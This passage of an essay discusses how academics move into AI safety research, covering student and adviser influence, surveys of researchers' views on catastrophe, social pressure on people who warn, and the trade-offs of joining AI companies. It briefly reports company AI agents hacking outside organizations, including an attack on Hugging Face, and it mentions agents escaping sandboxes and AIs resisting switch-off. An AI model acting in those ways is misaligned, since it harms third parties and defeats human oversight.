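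Viteri worked on SMT solving and theorem proving as Barrett's doctoral student. Around his fourth year he switched to alignment, which he believed was "the most morally significant project" open to him. Open Philanthropy recommended a $153,820 grant to Stanford for alignment research by Viteri and Barrett. At the costs assumed earlier for Aaronson's group, the grant would pay for one student for about two years. Open Philanthropy didn't say which of them proposed the work.

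Clark Barrett co-directs the Stanford Center for AI Safety, according to the center's *Our People* page. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Clark Barrett* page, he says that existential risk is one of the center's concerns, and that techniques for understanding and explaining complex AI systems will be crucial for reducing it. He doesn't mention a student as a reason for changing direction. His 2026 talk *When AI met AR* (AR stands for automated reasoning) was part of a seminar series on AI with quantitative safety guarantees.

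Most likely, Viteri changed direction with Barrett's support, while Barrett himself approached AI safety from automated reasoning. The case therefore doesn't show that Viteri redirected Barrett's research. Barrett's support still matters, because a student whose adviser refuses has to find another adviser or drop the idea.

Another Stanford grant suggests that students may have more power to end a professor's move into AI safety than to start one. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $1,337,600 over four years for Percy Liang, a machine learning professor, and about three graduate students to work on AI safety. Liang planned to spend about 20% of his research time on it, so three students working on it full-time would supply about 94% of the total research time. According to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, the most likely reason not to renew the grant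 was that Liang might decide alignment wasn't a good fit for him or his students. The funder also planned to judge how well the program brought students into the field. It later recommended another $1.5 million over three years, so the students presumably didn't find the work a poor fit.

### Professors who choose the students

Advisers usually influence their students' choice of research, rather than the other way around. When Tsimerman arrived at Princeton as a graduate student, he hoped to avoid analytic number theory, his least favorite subject as an undergraduate, but his adviser, Peter Sarnak, gave him a problem in it. Tsimerman told Quanta Magazine that he wasn't about to ask for a different one, since it took him three years to call Sarnak by his first name. Few first-year students will persuade a professor to change fields if a future Fields medallist didn't dare to ask for another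 problem.

Aaronson had already worked on safety at OpenAI when he advertised for doctoral students in alignment theory, so applications that mention alignment should rise at Texas because he asked for them. Someone who visited in 2028 and found his group full of alignment students could easily, but wrongly, conclude that they had drawn him into the subject.

Tsimerman went further and stopped taking graduate students. He expects AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. A doctorate takes at least twice that long, so a student who began a conventional project now might be preparing for a career that won't exist when they finish. He told Quanta Magazine that he wouldn't know how to guide a mathematics student "who's not very AI motivated," which leaves open whether he would have supervised a student who was. He has since joined OpenAI. In his case, students lost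 a possible adviser because the professor changed his mind.

His advice to students in general was milder. At the medallists' press conference, he encouraged them to keep learning and to engage with AI, Understanding AI reported. Other senior mathematicians give different advice. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo had received several pleas for guidance, including one from an undergraduate who had wanted an academic career and was now at a loss, and in *What should we tell our students?* (2026) he advised students to keep calm and carry on studying mathematics. In September, Ono told about 150 students, postdocs and professors at Berkeley that they might be graduating into a profession that didn't exist. The audience was angry and interrupted every slide with questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). A student who trusts Lozano-Robledo has little reason to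 ask an adviser for a safety topic.

### Evidence that students want AI safety

The best evidence would be a count of doctoral applications that name AI safety, compared with the number of places. Universities have the applications, but none seems to have published such a count. Most public evidence on applications is anecdotal. For example, one master's student asked in a comment under Aaronson's announcement how to become a strong applicant for interpretability research.

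By 2023 there were dozens of AI safety clubs at universities. Carnegie Mellon has a student group called the Carnegie AI Safety Initiative. CoRe Safe AI, the university's center for conceptual research, directs interested visitors to the group, so the center's researchers know about the students, but that doesn't mean the students' interest led to the center.

Money had helped to create that interest, though the students may be entirely sincere. *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (Anchorage Daily News, 2023) reports that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing talent to fight rogue AI. One fellowship could pay student leaders up to $80,000 a year plus expenses. At Stanford, two instructors, Luby and Edwards, received more than $1.5 million to start an initiative that supports student research and sponsors a club. A donor who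 pays for student clubs could therefore influence a professor who never applies for a grant, because her future applicants join those clubs.

It is also unclear who influences whom when a professor teaches a course on AI safety. Open Philanthropy gave $6,500 for an AI safety seminar that Dorsa Sadigh led at Stanford in 2020 (Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — AI Safety Seminar*), and $31,773 in 2023 for Daniel Brown's course at Utah (Open Philanthropy's *University of Utah — Course on Human-AI Alignment*). These sums are too small to make anyone teach a subject they dislike, so the professors were probably interested already. Students who take such a course may later ask to write a thesis on alignment, in which case the influence would run both ways.

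Professors who explain why they moved into AI safety usually cite the danger or an interesting problem. Aaronson, Barrett and Tsimerman don't say that students asked them to do it. But a professor might not notice a student's influence, or might prefer not to admit that a young student had changed their mind.

### The survey of early-career mathematicians

In autumn 2026, three early-career mathematicians at MIT surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 85% were graduate students. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* reports that 186 people (69.9% of those who answered the question) said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Romero (2026) gives more figures from the survey in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*.

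| Question | More hopeful answer | Less hopeful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | Rose: 9% | Fell: 70% |
| Getting a tenure-track job | Easier: 7% | Harder: 76% |
| Motivation to do research | Higher: 10% | Lower: 77% |
| Using AI for research | Enjoy it: 31% | Dislike it: 55% |

This matters to supervisors because students who doubt that they have a future in a subject will ask what else they could do with their training. AI safety has employers outside universities and can use mathematical training. Students are also becoming warier of traditional thesis problems. One respondent had avoided at least two projects for fear of spending two months on a known conjecture only for AI to solve it first. AI may be less likely to solve an alignment problem first if nobody has yet stated it properly, though such a problem may also take a student longer to finish.

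But the survey doesn't show that students are moving to AI safety or asking their supervisors to do so. One respondent was considering AI safety, if they became worried enough about existential risk and thought they could make a difference. A few others thought the danger to humanity mattered far more than the future of mathematics. None of the printed comments describes asking a supervisor for a safety topic, but the organizers printed only about half the comments, chosen at random, so others may have mentioned it.

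Several respondents described pressure from their professors instead. One said an adviser expected the group to use AI heavily, and another had often seen professors push AI on students who wanted human mentoring. These complaints concern AI as a research tool, but they suggest that in mathematics it is often professors who urge students to adapt.

The 70% figure also doesn't show how many students will leave, because a student whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as one whose chance fell from 50% to 5%. The organizers, who call the survey an informal temperature check, shared it through colleagues, department mailing lists and group chats, so there is no response rate, and people who were upset about AI may have been more likely to answer. Almost everyone replied before October 6, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems, so the mood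 may be worse now.

### The student's risk

A professor and a student who take on the same hard problem don't take the same risk. Suppose a professor gives six students separate alignment problems, each with a 30% chance of producing a good thesis, and the results are independent of one another. Then

Chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88%

The professor can be fairly confident of having something to show for the change of direction, but each student still has a 70% chance of failure. A conscientious supervisor will therefore give students less risky problems than she would choose for herself. This is one way concern for students leads to the streetlighting that Wentworth and Yudkowsky complain about.

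A supervisor who is new to AI safety adds to the risk. She may not know whether a problem is the right size for a thesis. AI safety employers may also give her recommendation less weight, because when doctoral applicants changed discipline, the letters that seemed to help came from people who had already published in the new one. A second adviser who knows alignment would help with both problems.

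Changes in hiring might reduce this risk. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, propose that departments judge young mathematicians more by talks, discussion, oral examinations and collaborative work, instead of treating papers alone as decisive. That would favor a student who understood a hard alignment problem deeply but had published little on it. But a student starting a doctorate now can't count on hiring committees changing before she graduates.

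A company that hires a professor's best alignment student in the third year solves the student's problem of finding a job, but the professor loses the person who was teaching her the subject and may go back to topics the rest of the group knows. Short visits are less disruptive. ARC takes graduate students and postdocs for about ten weeks, after which a student can return and finish the thesis.

Some students would push a professor away from such arrangements. In *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, published in August 2026, Tasmin Chu argued that mathematicians have a moral obligation not to collaborate with AI companies or help improve their models. Coda Story identifies her as a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology. She objects to the companies, so a student who agreed with her might happily study AI safety at a university but refuse to work on a project with OpenAI. Even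 one such student could be an obstacle for a professor who needs access to the most advanced models.

Professors may also come to need students less. In remarks that OpenAI posted on its forum in March 2026, Terence Tao said that mathematicians can give AI some of the tedious work they might once have forced graduate students to do. One survey respondent feared that administrators would compare $2,000 of AI use with a $40,000 postdoc and choose the AI. If this happens, applicants will have less bargaining power, and professors who don't want to work on safety will find it easier to ignore applicants who do.

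### What would settle the question

There is very little evidence that students cause established professors to move into AI safety. The mechanisms are plausible, and Viteri's case shows that a student can lead a joint project with a senior adviser, but no documented case shows a student redirecting a professor's whole research program. There is much better evidence of professors recruiting students into the field, since Aaronson publicly sought students for a subject he had already chosen.

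One way to tell whether a doctoral student has changed a professor's direction is to leave out that student's papers and see whether the professor's other papers change, and whether the professor takes another safety student after the first one graduates. Counting all of the professor's safety papers before and after the student arrives would be misleading, because in many fields advisers put their names on their students' papers. A professor who publishes ten papers a year and takes on a student who writes two about safety goes from 0% safety papers to 17%, even if nothing else in the group has changed.

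Admissions records could provide a comparison group, because every year some professors offer a place to an applicant who wants to work on AI safety but goes elsewhere. Like the professors whose applicants accepted, they were willing to supervise the topic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of safety papers among professors' other work rises from 5% to 15% when the applicant accepts and from 5% to 12% when the applicant declines. The student's arrival would then account for about 3 of the 10 percentage points.

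The comparison would be imperfect because applicants may prefer professors who already seem more enthusiastic about safety. Researchers could reduce this problem by looking at applicants who chose for unrelated reasons, such as a partner's job. They could also ask professors when they first considered the subject and check the answers against old emails and grant proposals. A few universities with large AI departments could probably do this with their existing records.

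## How colleagues respond to warnings of catastrophe

A professor who comes to fear a catastrophe from AI may not tell her colleagues, because she expects them to think less of her. Yoshua Bengio's account of his own change of mind suggests that she may also have resisted the idea herself, long before any colleague could react to it.

### Why Bengio resisted the arguments

On May 31, 2023, the BBC ran a headline saying that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio replied in his essay on the psychology of AI researchers that he had never told the BBC or any other media this. He had said that the subject was emotionally challenging for people in the field, especially those who, like him, had built their careers and identities around doing something useful for humanity. He was questioning whether the direction of his research still matched his values. Colleagues who saw only the headline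 could easily have concluded that he had disowned almost four decades of work.

When Bengio read Russell's argument in 2019, he didn't fully absorb what it meant for his own career. He continued to feel good about his research, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to misuse and catastrophe. Bengio thinks most researchers want to see themselves as good people who contribute to society. It hurts to consider that their work could be greatly destructive, so they brush the thought aside or look for reassuring arguments. Such arguments were common in the field. When ChatGPT appeared, he first looked for its failures and found some. He was impressed only after another month or two of use.

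Colleagues seem to have influenced Bengio mainly by sharing the assumptions that let him set the danger aside. He doesn't mention fear of ridicule as a reason for his earlier silence. His explanation resembles what Wentworth calls flinching away, with the advantage of being a first-hand account. But it is still a recollection, and he admits that biases probably affect his present view too. A professor who has founded a safety institute depends on the danger being real for her career and identity, so the same psychology could keep her worried after the evidence had changed.

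Bengio also recalls a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard that helps explain why warnings irritate some scientists. Fermi saw perhaps a 10% chance of a nuclear chain reaction and thought the conservative response was to play down the possibility. Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. A professor who warns of a 10% risk is being cautious in Szilard's sense, but a colleague who thinks like Fermi may find her reckless.

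### Ridicule and respect

In the same essay, Bengio objected to people who ridicule others' views as science fiction, and pointed out that nuclear power and spaceflight had once been science fiction too. He objected equally to people who are certain of doom. LeCun and Jordan were still using the phrase "science fiction" in 2026, but Jordan made an exception for Bengio's own safety research.

Other academics' experiences vary. Krueger found the subject taboo, while the anonymous mathematician who persuaded about 20 people was received much better, though only in private. The Royal Society fellows who asked for an AI "emergency" were among many who did so. Timing probably explains part of the difference, since Krueger started raising the subject more than a decade ago.

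### The 2022 survey of language researchers

Academics may also stay silent because they misjudge what their colleagues think. If many people privately hold a view but believe that few others do, each of them keeps quiet, and their silence seems to confirm that few people hold it. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Researchers who want to detect it in a survey have to ask people both what they believe and what they think others believe.

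In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. They recruited people through a professional mailing list, Twitter, a conference and personal emails. Of the 480 who finished, 327 had co-written at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of all researchers who had done so. Respondents agreed or disagreed with each statement, then predicted what share of researchers with that publication record would agree, choosing a band such as 20–40%.

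| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and its risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
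| Scaling up existing methods could solve any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |

The researchers badly misjudged how much their colleagues believed in scaling, but their average prediction of how many considered a catastrophe plausible was off by only one percentage point. As a group, they knew that roughly a third of them held this view, which counts against the idea that AI researchers in 2022 were secretly worried and thought they were alone.

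Individual guesses could still have been far off, even with an accurate average. If two-thirds of respondents had chosen the lowest band and one-third the highest, the average would also have been about 37%, but no guess would have been close. Michael and colleagues also warn that people who are unsure tend to guess near the middle. Concern was higher among women (46%) and people who identified as underrepresented minorities (53%), so someone who hears mostly from other groups may underestimate how common it is.

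"Plausible" is also a weak word. A reader of *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a forum post by one of the survey's organizers, pointed out that it could mean a 1% chance or merely that something isn't impossible. Another reader had expected fewer NLP researchers to take the risks of AGI seriously. Outsiders may misjudge a field in this way more often than the people who work in it.

### The AI Impacts surveys

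AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers about extreme outcomes since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 survey of 738 respondents and the 2023 survey of 2,778, and compares them with the 2016 survey. One question asks respondents to assume that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then estimate the likelihood of various long-run outcomes. The worst option is "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example.

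| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean chance | | 14% | 9% |
| Gave it at least a 10% chance | | 48% | 38% |
| Wanted society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Between the last two surveys, Bengio and Hinton began to speak out and hundreds of experts signed the statement on extinction risk. Yet the median researcher's estimate didn't rise, and the mean fell. Public warnings may therefore have increased more because researchers became willing to speak than because beliefs changed across the field. A few hundred people could also have changed their minds, as Bengio did, without moving the median in a field of many thousands.

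Another survey result helps explain why colleagues can respond to a warning with condescension. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers how far people's concerns about future risks from AI came from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". The question covered the public's concerns as well as experts', so a respondent could give extinction a 5% chance and still think most worried people misunderstood the research. A number theorist who warns of catastrophe is more open to this charge than Bengio, whom nobody can plausibly accuse of misunderstanding neural networks.

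Some researchers distrust the surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part and objected to questions framed from an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many skeptics refused for that reason, the results would exaggerate concern. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, that about 15% of those invited replied, and that people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median of 5%. This is good evidence against the charge that committed believers produced the median, but it doesn't show that people who have hardly thought about extinction can estimate its probability.

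### Newer surveys

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 4,260 responses to a larger survey from the summer of 2024, representing about 4% of the researchers emailed. When asked an open question about what worried them most, only 3.4% gave answers concerning existential risk and 4.0% alignment and control, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 5.1% for hype. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results above, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could easily name misinformation as their main worry. If both surveys are right, a professor who warns of extinction is talking to colleagues who mostly don't rule it out but worry more about something else.

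Researchers' responses vary widely with whether they consider AGI inevitable. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 51% of respondents did. Among them, 5% mentioned existential risk or alignment and 2% mentioned hype. Among those who didn't, 1% mentioned existential risk or alignment and 10% mentioned hype. Researchers in some laboratories may therefore be sympathetic to warnings of catastrophe, while those in others may dismiss them as hype.

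*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 78% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Perhaps learning the arguments makes people worry, or perhaps people who find the subject silly don't read about it.

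The most recent of these surveys, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), used the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds and usually see a summary of the group's answers before revising their own. This directly addresses the problem of experts misjudging one another's opinions. The study surveyed 272 international experts over three rounds in late 2025. They judged that, if the world carried on as usual, 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The study counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. The result shows that experts will now assign high probabilities to AI disasters, but it does not show that they expect extinction.

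Opinion has probably shifted since the larger surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, in the nine months to spring 2026, its panel raised its expectations of AI's impact. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* described the question of extinction as having moved from the margins to mainstream scientific debate, but its figures for AI researchers' views still came from the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

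Academics usually judge their colleagues' opinions from the conversations they happen to have, which can mislead them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before an event at Harvard, the median attendee put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 40–60%. The median AI researcher had said 5% to a similar question in 2023. A professor would greatly overestimate agreement if she judged opinion by the people who came to her talks, and might underestimate it if she judged by the silence at a faculty lunch.

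### How one speaker can start others talking

Suppose that ten researchers in a department all privately believe AI could cause a catastrophe. Each has a threshold, the amount of public support she needs to hear before she will say so herself:

A researcher speaks when support so far ≥ her threshold

In a group of ten colleagues, nine speak only once the total weight of the opinions already voiced reaches their personal thresholds, which are 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Each adds 1 to the total when she speaks. The tenth speaks whatever the others do. If she is a new postdoc whose opinion also counts as 1, nobody else reaches their threshold, and a visitor who heard only her would conclude that one person in ten was worried.

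Now suppose the tenth is a respected professor whose opinion counts as 3.

| | Who speaks | Total support |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The professor | 3 |
| Next | Those with thresholds 2, 3 and 3 | 6 |
| Next | Those with thresholds 4, 5 and 6 | 9 |
| Next | Those with thresholds 7, 8 and 9 | 12 |

All ten end up speaking, although nobody's private belief has changed. But if the researchers with thresholds of 4, 5 and 6 had each needed 7, support would have stopped at 6, with four people speaking. The number of public warnings is therefore a poor measure of how many people are worried.

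The warnings of spring 2023 look a little like this, with Bengio and Hinton in the professor's role. But GPT-4 came out at the same time and gave everyone a new reason to worry, so there might have been many warnings even if nobody had influenced anyone else. In the 2022 survey, language researchers already had a fair idea, on average, of how much their colleagues agreed. This suggests that a respected speaker does more than tell colleagues that others agree, and may mainly make it less embarrassing to say so.

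Social pressure can also produce insincere agreement. If some of the ten didn't really fear AI, they might still join in once enough respected people had spoken. A respected skeptic can have the opposite effect, and LeCun's opinion presumably counts for at least 3 in many machine learning departments. Influence also depends on the audience, so a Fields medallist may have a lot of it among mathematicians and much less among people who train neural networks.

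### Reactions to Tsimerman

Colleagues can respond to a researcher's career move without answering the warning behind it. When Tsimerman announced that he would join OpenAI, Luca Ambrogioni joked about hiring Lionel Messi as a project manager. The joke compliments Tsimerman's talent and implies that OpenAI would waste it, but it doesn't address whether AI is dangerous.

BetaKit quotes Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia, as saying that mathematics has no larger award to win than the Fields Medal, and that for a competitive person the game "is now being played very differently." These incentives may explain why a top mathematician would leave the field, but that explanation could be true whether or not Tsimerman is right about the danger.

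The German science magazine Spektrum reported that Tsimerman had been harshly criticized for withdrawing from mathematical research to work on AI at OpenAI. A critic could object to the loss for mathematics, or to his choice of employer, and still share his fear of AI. People who are very frightened of AI may well dislike a move to OpenAI more than people who think the danger is imaginary do.

The timing probably helped him, because OpenAI and Anthropic had just disclosed that their agents had hacked outside organizations. He also kept speaking out. Days after the announcement, according to BetaKit, he welcomed an open letter from employees of the leading AI companies calling for American infrastructure that could pause or slow AI development.

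### Whether academics lose jobs, grants or papers

Criticism of an opinion is a normal part of academic life, even when it is rude. A penalty is a decision against a person because of what she has said about catastrophe, as when a department refuses to hire her, a panel turns down her grant or a reviewer rejects her paper. Bengio described discomfort, Krueger described researchers' fear for their careers, and Spektrum reported criticism. These difficulties are real, but they aren't documented cases of a lost job, grant or publication.

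Academics could easily be penalized for warning of catastrophe without anyone being able to prove it. Hiring committees seldom explain their decisions to the people they reject, and letters about tenure are usually confidential. A reviewer who finds the idea of extinction absurd can write that the experiments are weak. If everyone in a field kept quiet for fear of penalties, there would also be few penalties to record. And if a professor warns of catastrophe and changes subject in the same year, the pivot penalty could reduce her citations even if nobody minded the warning.

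The leading machine learning conferences now accept hundreds of AI safety papers a year, so reviewers don't reject the whole subject. But a paper on interpretability needn't mention extinction, and reviewers may welcome the research even if they dislike warnings of catastrophe.

Researchers could test whether reviewers penalize warnings of catastrophe by giving them the same grant proposal with and without a paragraph about the applicant's fear of human extinction. If reviewers would fund 20% of the ordinary proposals and 15% of those with the paragraph, the experiment would need about 900 reviews of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An applicant could therefore hardly tell from her own rejections that her chances had fallen by a quarter.

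Bengio and Tsimerman, two of the most famous academics to give such warnings, have both attracted public attention and money for new organizations. But they were eminent before they spoke out, so their experience is a poor guide for a little-known professor, who might get a workshop invitation and some teasing from colleagues.

### Speaking with and without tenure

Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes. If tenured professors warn of catastrophe more often than their younger colleagues, it is probably because they have less to lose or are asked for their opinion more often, rather than because they are more worried.

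An assistant professor has good reason to worry even if almost all of her colleagues are tolerant. Suppose that eight outside experts write letters for her tenure case, and that each has a 5% chance of marking her down for her views on extinction. Then

Chance of at least one hostile letter = 1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

One such letter might not prevent her from getting tenure, but she can't know in advance who will write it or how the department will read it. A tenured professor no longer faces that vote, though reviewers and grant panels still judge her work. The risk may also affect what junior researchers study. Michael and colleagues describe, as an example and not a finding, an early-career researcher who avoids a topic she considers important because she thinks the community doesn't value it and reviewers would reject her work on it.

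Individual cases don't follow this pattern neatly. Krueger apparently didn't have tenure when he spoke up. Bengio had a secure post in 2019, but that couldn't help him say something he hadn't yet accepted.

In the threshold example, the postdoc takes the larger risk and has the smaller effect, so it makes sense for tenured professors to speak first. They can also make candor less risky for junior colleagues, for instance by stating their own estimate of the probability of extinction in a seminar before asking for anyone else's. Meanwhile, an assistant professor can publish research on agents that escape from sandboxes without telling her department how likely she thinks extinction is.

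## Staying at the university or joining a company

A tenured professor can say what she likes about AI and keep her job, but she usually can't study the strongest models until a company releases them. If she joins the company, she can see them earlier, but she will have to be more careful about what she says.

### What each workplace offers

Researchers inside an AI company can examine a model while it is still in training and run experiments that few university grants could pay for. University groups mostly work with models the public can already use, as do nonprofits unless a company gives them special access. Some government institutes test models before release, but only because the developers agree to it. These institutes can also help academics who stay at their universities. UK AISI, for example, provides computing power with its Alignment Project grants.

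| | University | Company | Nonprofit | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest models | After release | Before release | Usually after release | Some before release |
| Computing power | Limited by grants | Most | Depends on donors | Between the two |
| Freedom to publish | High | Needs approval | High | Sensitive results stay secret |
| Freedom to criticize | High with tenure | Low | High, except perhaps of donors | Limited for officials |
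| Influence on products | Indirect | Direct, if managers agree | Indirect | Through tests and advice |

These are typical cases, and there are many exceptions. The Daily Bruin reports that computer science laboratories at UCLA work with Amazon and other companies, so a professor there may have a partner she would rather not offend. Aaronson was working at OpenAI in 2022 when he gave a public lecture describing his watermark for AI-written text, which the company had not released.

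### Tsimerman's choice

When someone asked the four new Fields medallists at the July 2026 press conference what they would do next, Tsimerman said he was going to OpenAI. Of the other three, one planned to keep working on partial differential equations, one wanted to experiment with AI and one had no idea (Cohen, 2026, *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI*).

He had compared companies with universities before. As a graduate student he spent two months at the trading firm Jane Street and worked part-time for another investment firm. He told Quanta Magazine that he liked the hard problems but preferred the longer, freer projects of mathematical research. This time he chose the company because, as BetaKit reports he told the *Toronto Star*, the best place for him to work on AI safety was inside a machine learning lab. He doesn't regard this as leaving mathematics. According to Cohen, he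 wants to use its formal language and methods of verification to measure AI's progress and understand its decisions. He also hopes for proofs that large systems of AI agents won't act in unintended ways. Part of the attraction is probably that companies run the most advanced of these systems.

His fears were already in print. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, set out to answer people who hear that AI could kill everyone and ask, "But how?" Andrew Critch was then at the Berkeley center that Russell founded. The two of them classify every possible case by asking whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who. This gives five categories:

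- Nobody intends it. Robots come to dominate the economy, and farmland becomes more profitable under solar panels than under crops, so people starve.
- A state intends it. Governments program drones to retaliate automatically, and small border violations escalate into a world war.
- An institution intends it. A robotics company at war with its own government releases a deadly pathogen, after developing a vaccine for its staff.
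- An individual or small group intends it. People get used to committing atrocities in simulated worlds, and some come to want the real thing.
- An AI system intends it.

A case that fits several categories goes into the first one that applies. Someone who means to kill only part of humanity but ends up killing nearly everyone also counts as having intended to kill.

The categories cover everything only because Critch and Tsimerman define them that way, and the paper doesn't estimate how likely any of the stories is or offer solutions. Critch and Tsimerman think there are many solutions, but most require somebody to hold the power to prevent a catastrophe, and they considered the question of who should hold it too political for the paper. They wanted to make the subject easier to raise, because people who find such scenarios plausible may still feel odd mentioning them.

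The story about the robotics company is relevant to what Tsimerman did next. As the company comes into conflict with governments, employees who still trust the authorities either quit or accept the company's leaders as their own. The remaining staff are increasingly hostile to outside control. Something milder could happen in a real company. Suppose 30 of its 100 safety researchers would object to a risky release. If 20 of them resign in protest, the share who would object falls from 30% to 12.5% (10 of 80). This is a good argument for worried people to stay, although it isn't in the paper. But those who stay might change their minds, as some employees in the story did.

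### Whether he resigned

Tsimerman almost certainly took leave from the University of Toronto rather than giving up his professorship, though reports differ. BetaKit wrote that he was leaving the university, and mathbabe's *AI Skeptics* (2026), which announces a podcast interview with him, refers to his decision "to leave his math professorship." But Cohen and Hemmadi both say he took leave, and the podcast TOE, which interviewed him ten days after the medal, says he was leaving academia temporarily. Be Giant still described him as a Toronto professor in September. BetaKit's wording may just be loose, since it links to a *Toronto Star* article whose web address includes the words "is taking a leave."

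Less than seven weeks after the press conference, he announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which he co-founded and serves as scientific director. Be Giant describes it as unaffiliated with any company. It isn't publicly clear whether he also still works for OpenAI, or how long his leave will last. Critch has joined the institute too. He and Tsimerman are organizing a winter school with Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, according to SLMath, a mathematics institute in Berkeley. The school's subject is mechanistic estimation, an attempt to work out how a neural network behaves on average from its internal structure, without running it on a huge number of examples.

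Tsimerman seems to think that mathematicians need to be near the companies but don't all need to work for them, since the institute's visitors will keep their university jobs. He told Be Giant that the institute would be "thrilled to be scooped" on safe superintelligence before it opened, an outcome that a company with shareholders would find harder to welcome.

### The watermark OpenAI didn't use

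From 2022 to 2024, Aaronson worked at OpenAI, where he had an idea for watermarking its chatbot's output. An engineer built a working prototype, but OpenAI never deployed it. Aaronson says this was partly because the company feared that customers would leave.

The fear was reasonable. A student who uses a chatbot to write essays will prefer one that doesn't watermark them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would lose 10% of its users if it alone used a watermark, but only 1% if all its competitors did too. Every company might accept the 1%, but none would want to go first. Solving this would take an agreement among the companies or a law, rather than better mathematics from Aaronson, and a professor outside the company can argue for either at least as well as an employee can. One of his readers thought no watermark would get far unless the large technology companies united behind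 it. Aaronson noted that a California bill to require watermarks covered sound and pictures but exempted text.

Google DeepMind, where Aaronson didn't work, did deploy a very similar method, though in 2025 people still had to apply for access to the detector, which limited its use. Aaronson had explained his method publicly, so engineers elsewhere could learn from it, but Google DeepMind might well have built its own version anyway. The case gives some reason to doubt that researchers have to work inside a company to influence products. It also gives professors who join a company a reason to ask in advance what they will be free to publish if the company doesn't use their work.

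His time at OpenAI still changed his research, since his group in Texas continues some of the work he began there. Two years at a company may be a good way to redirect a professor's university research program, even if the company uses nothing the professor invents.

### Speaking from inside a company

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023, at 75, after about ten years of dividing his time between the company and the University of Toronto. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how this affected Google. He wasn't resigning in protest, and said that Google had acted very responsibly. It seems that nobody had to forbid him to speak, because he felt that an employee should consider his employer's interests. Leaving was easier for him than it would be for most people, because he was already past the usual retirement age and famous enough to get an audience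 anywhere.

Resigning can draw attention to a warning. In September 2026 a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic left the industry, accusing both companies of "playing with our lives" (AFP's *They're playing with our lives* (2026)). The Daily Bruin, which identifies him as Jacob Coxon, reports that his announcement prompted other researchers to disclose that they thought AI could cause human extinction. But a researcher who resigns can't repeat the protest at the same company and can no longer object in its meetings.

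Staying and objecting has risks too. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, gives both sides. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said they feared the way the company had talked about the firings would discourage others from disagreeing openly.

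Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. Even if OpenAI is right, the case shows that a researcher's job at a company can depend on how managers write and interpret the rules about information. A university would normally have to justify dismissing a tenured professor to a panel that includes other professors.

A professor on leave also has some of that protection inside the company. If OpenAI fired her, she could go back to her university, whereas a 28-year-old colleague might lose an income and perhaps a visa. Professors on leave may therefore be the employees who risk the least by objecting. Company shares could weaken this advantage, since someone who expects to make several million dollars by staying another year also has a lot to lose.

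### Barak's two jobs

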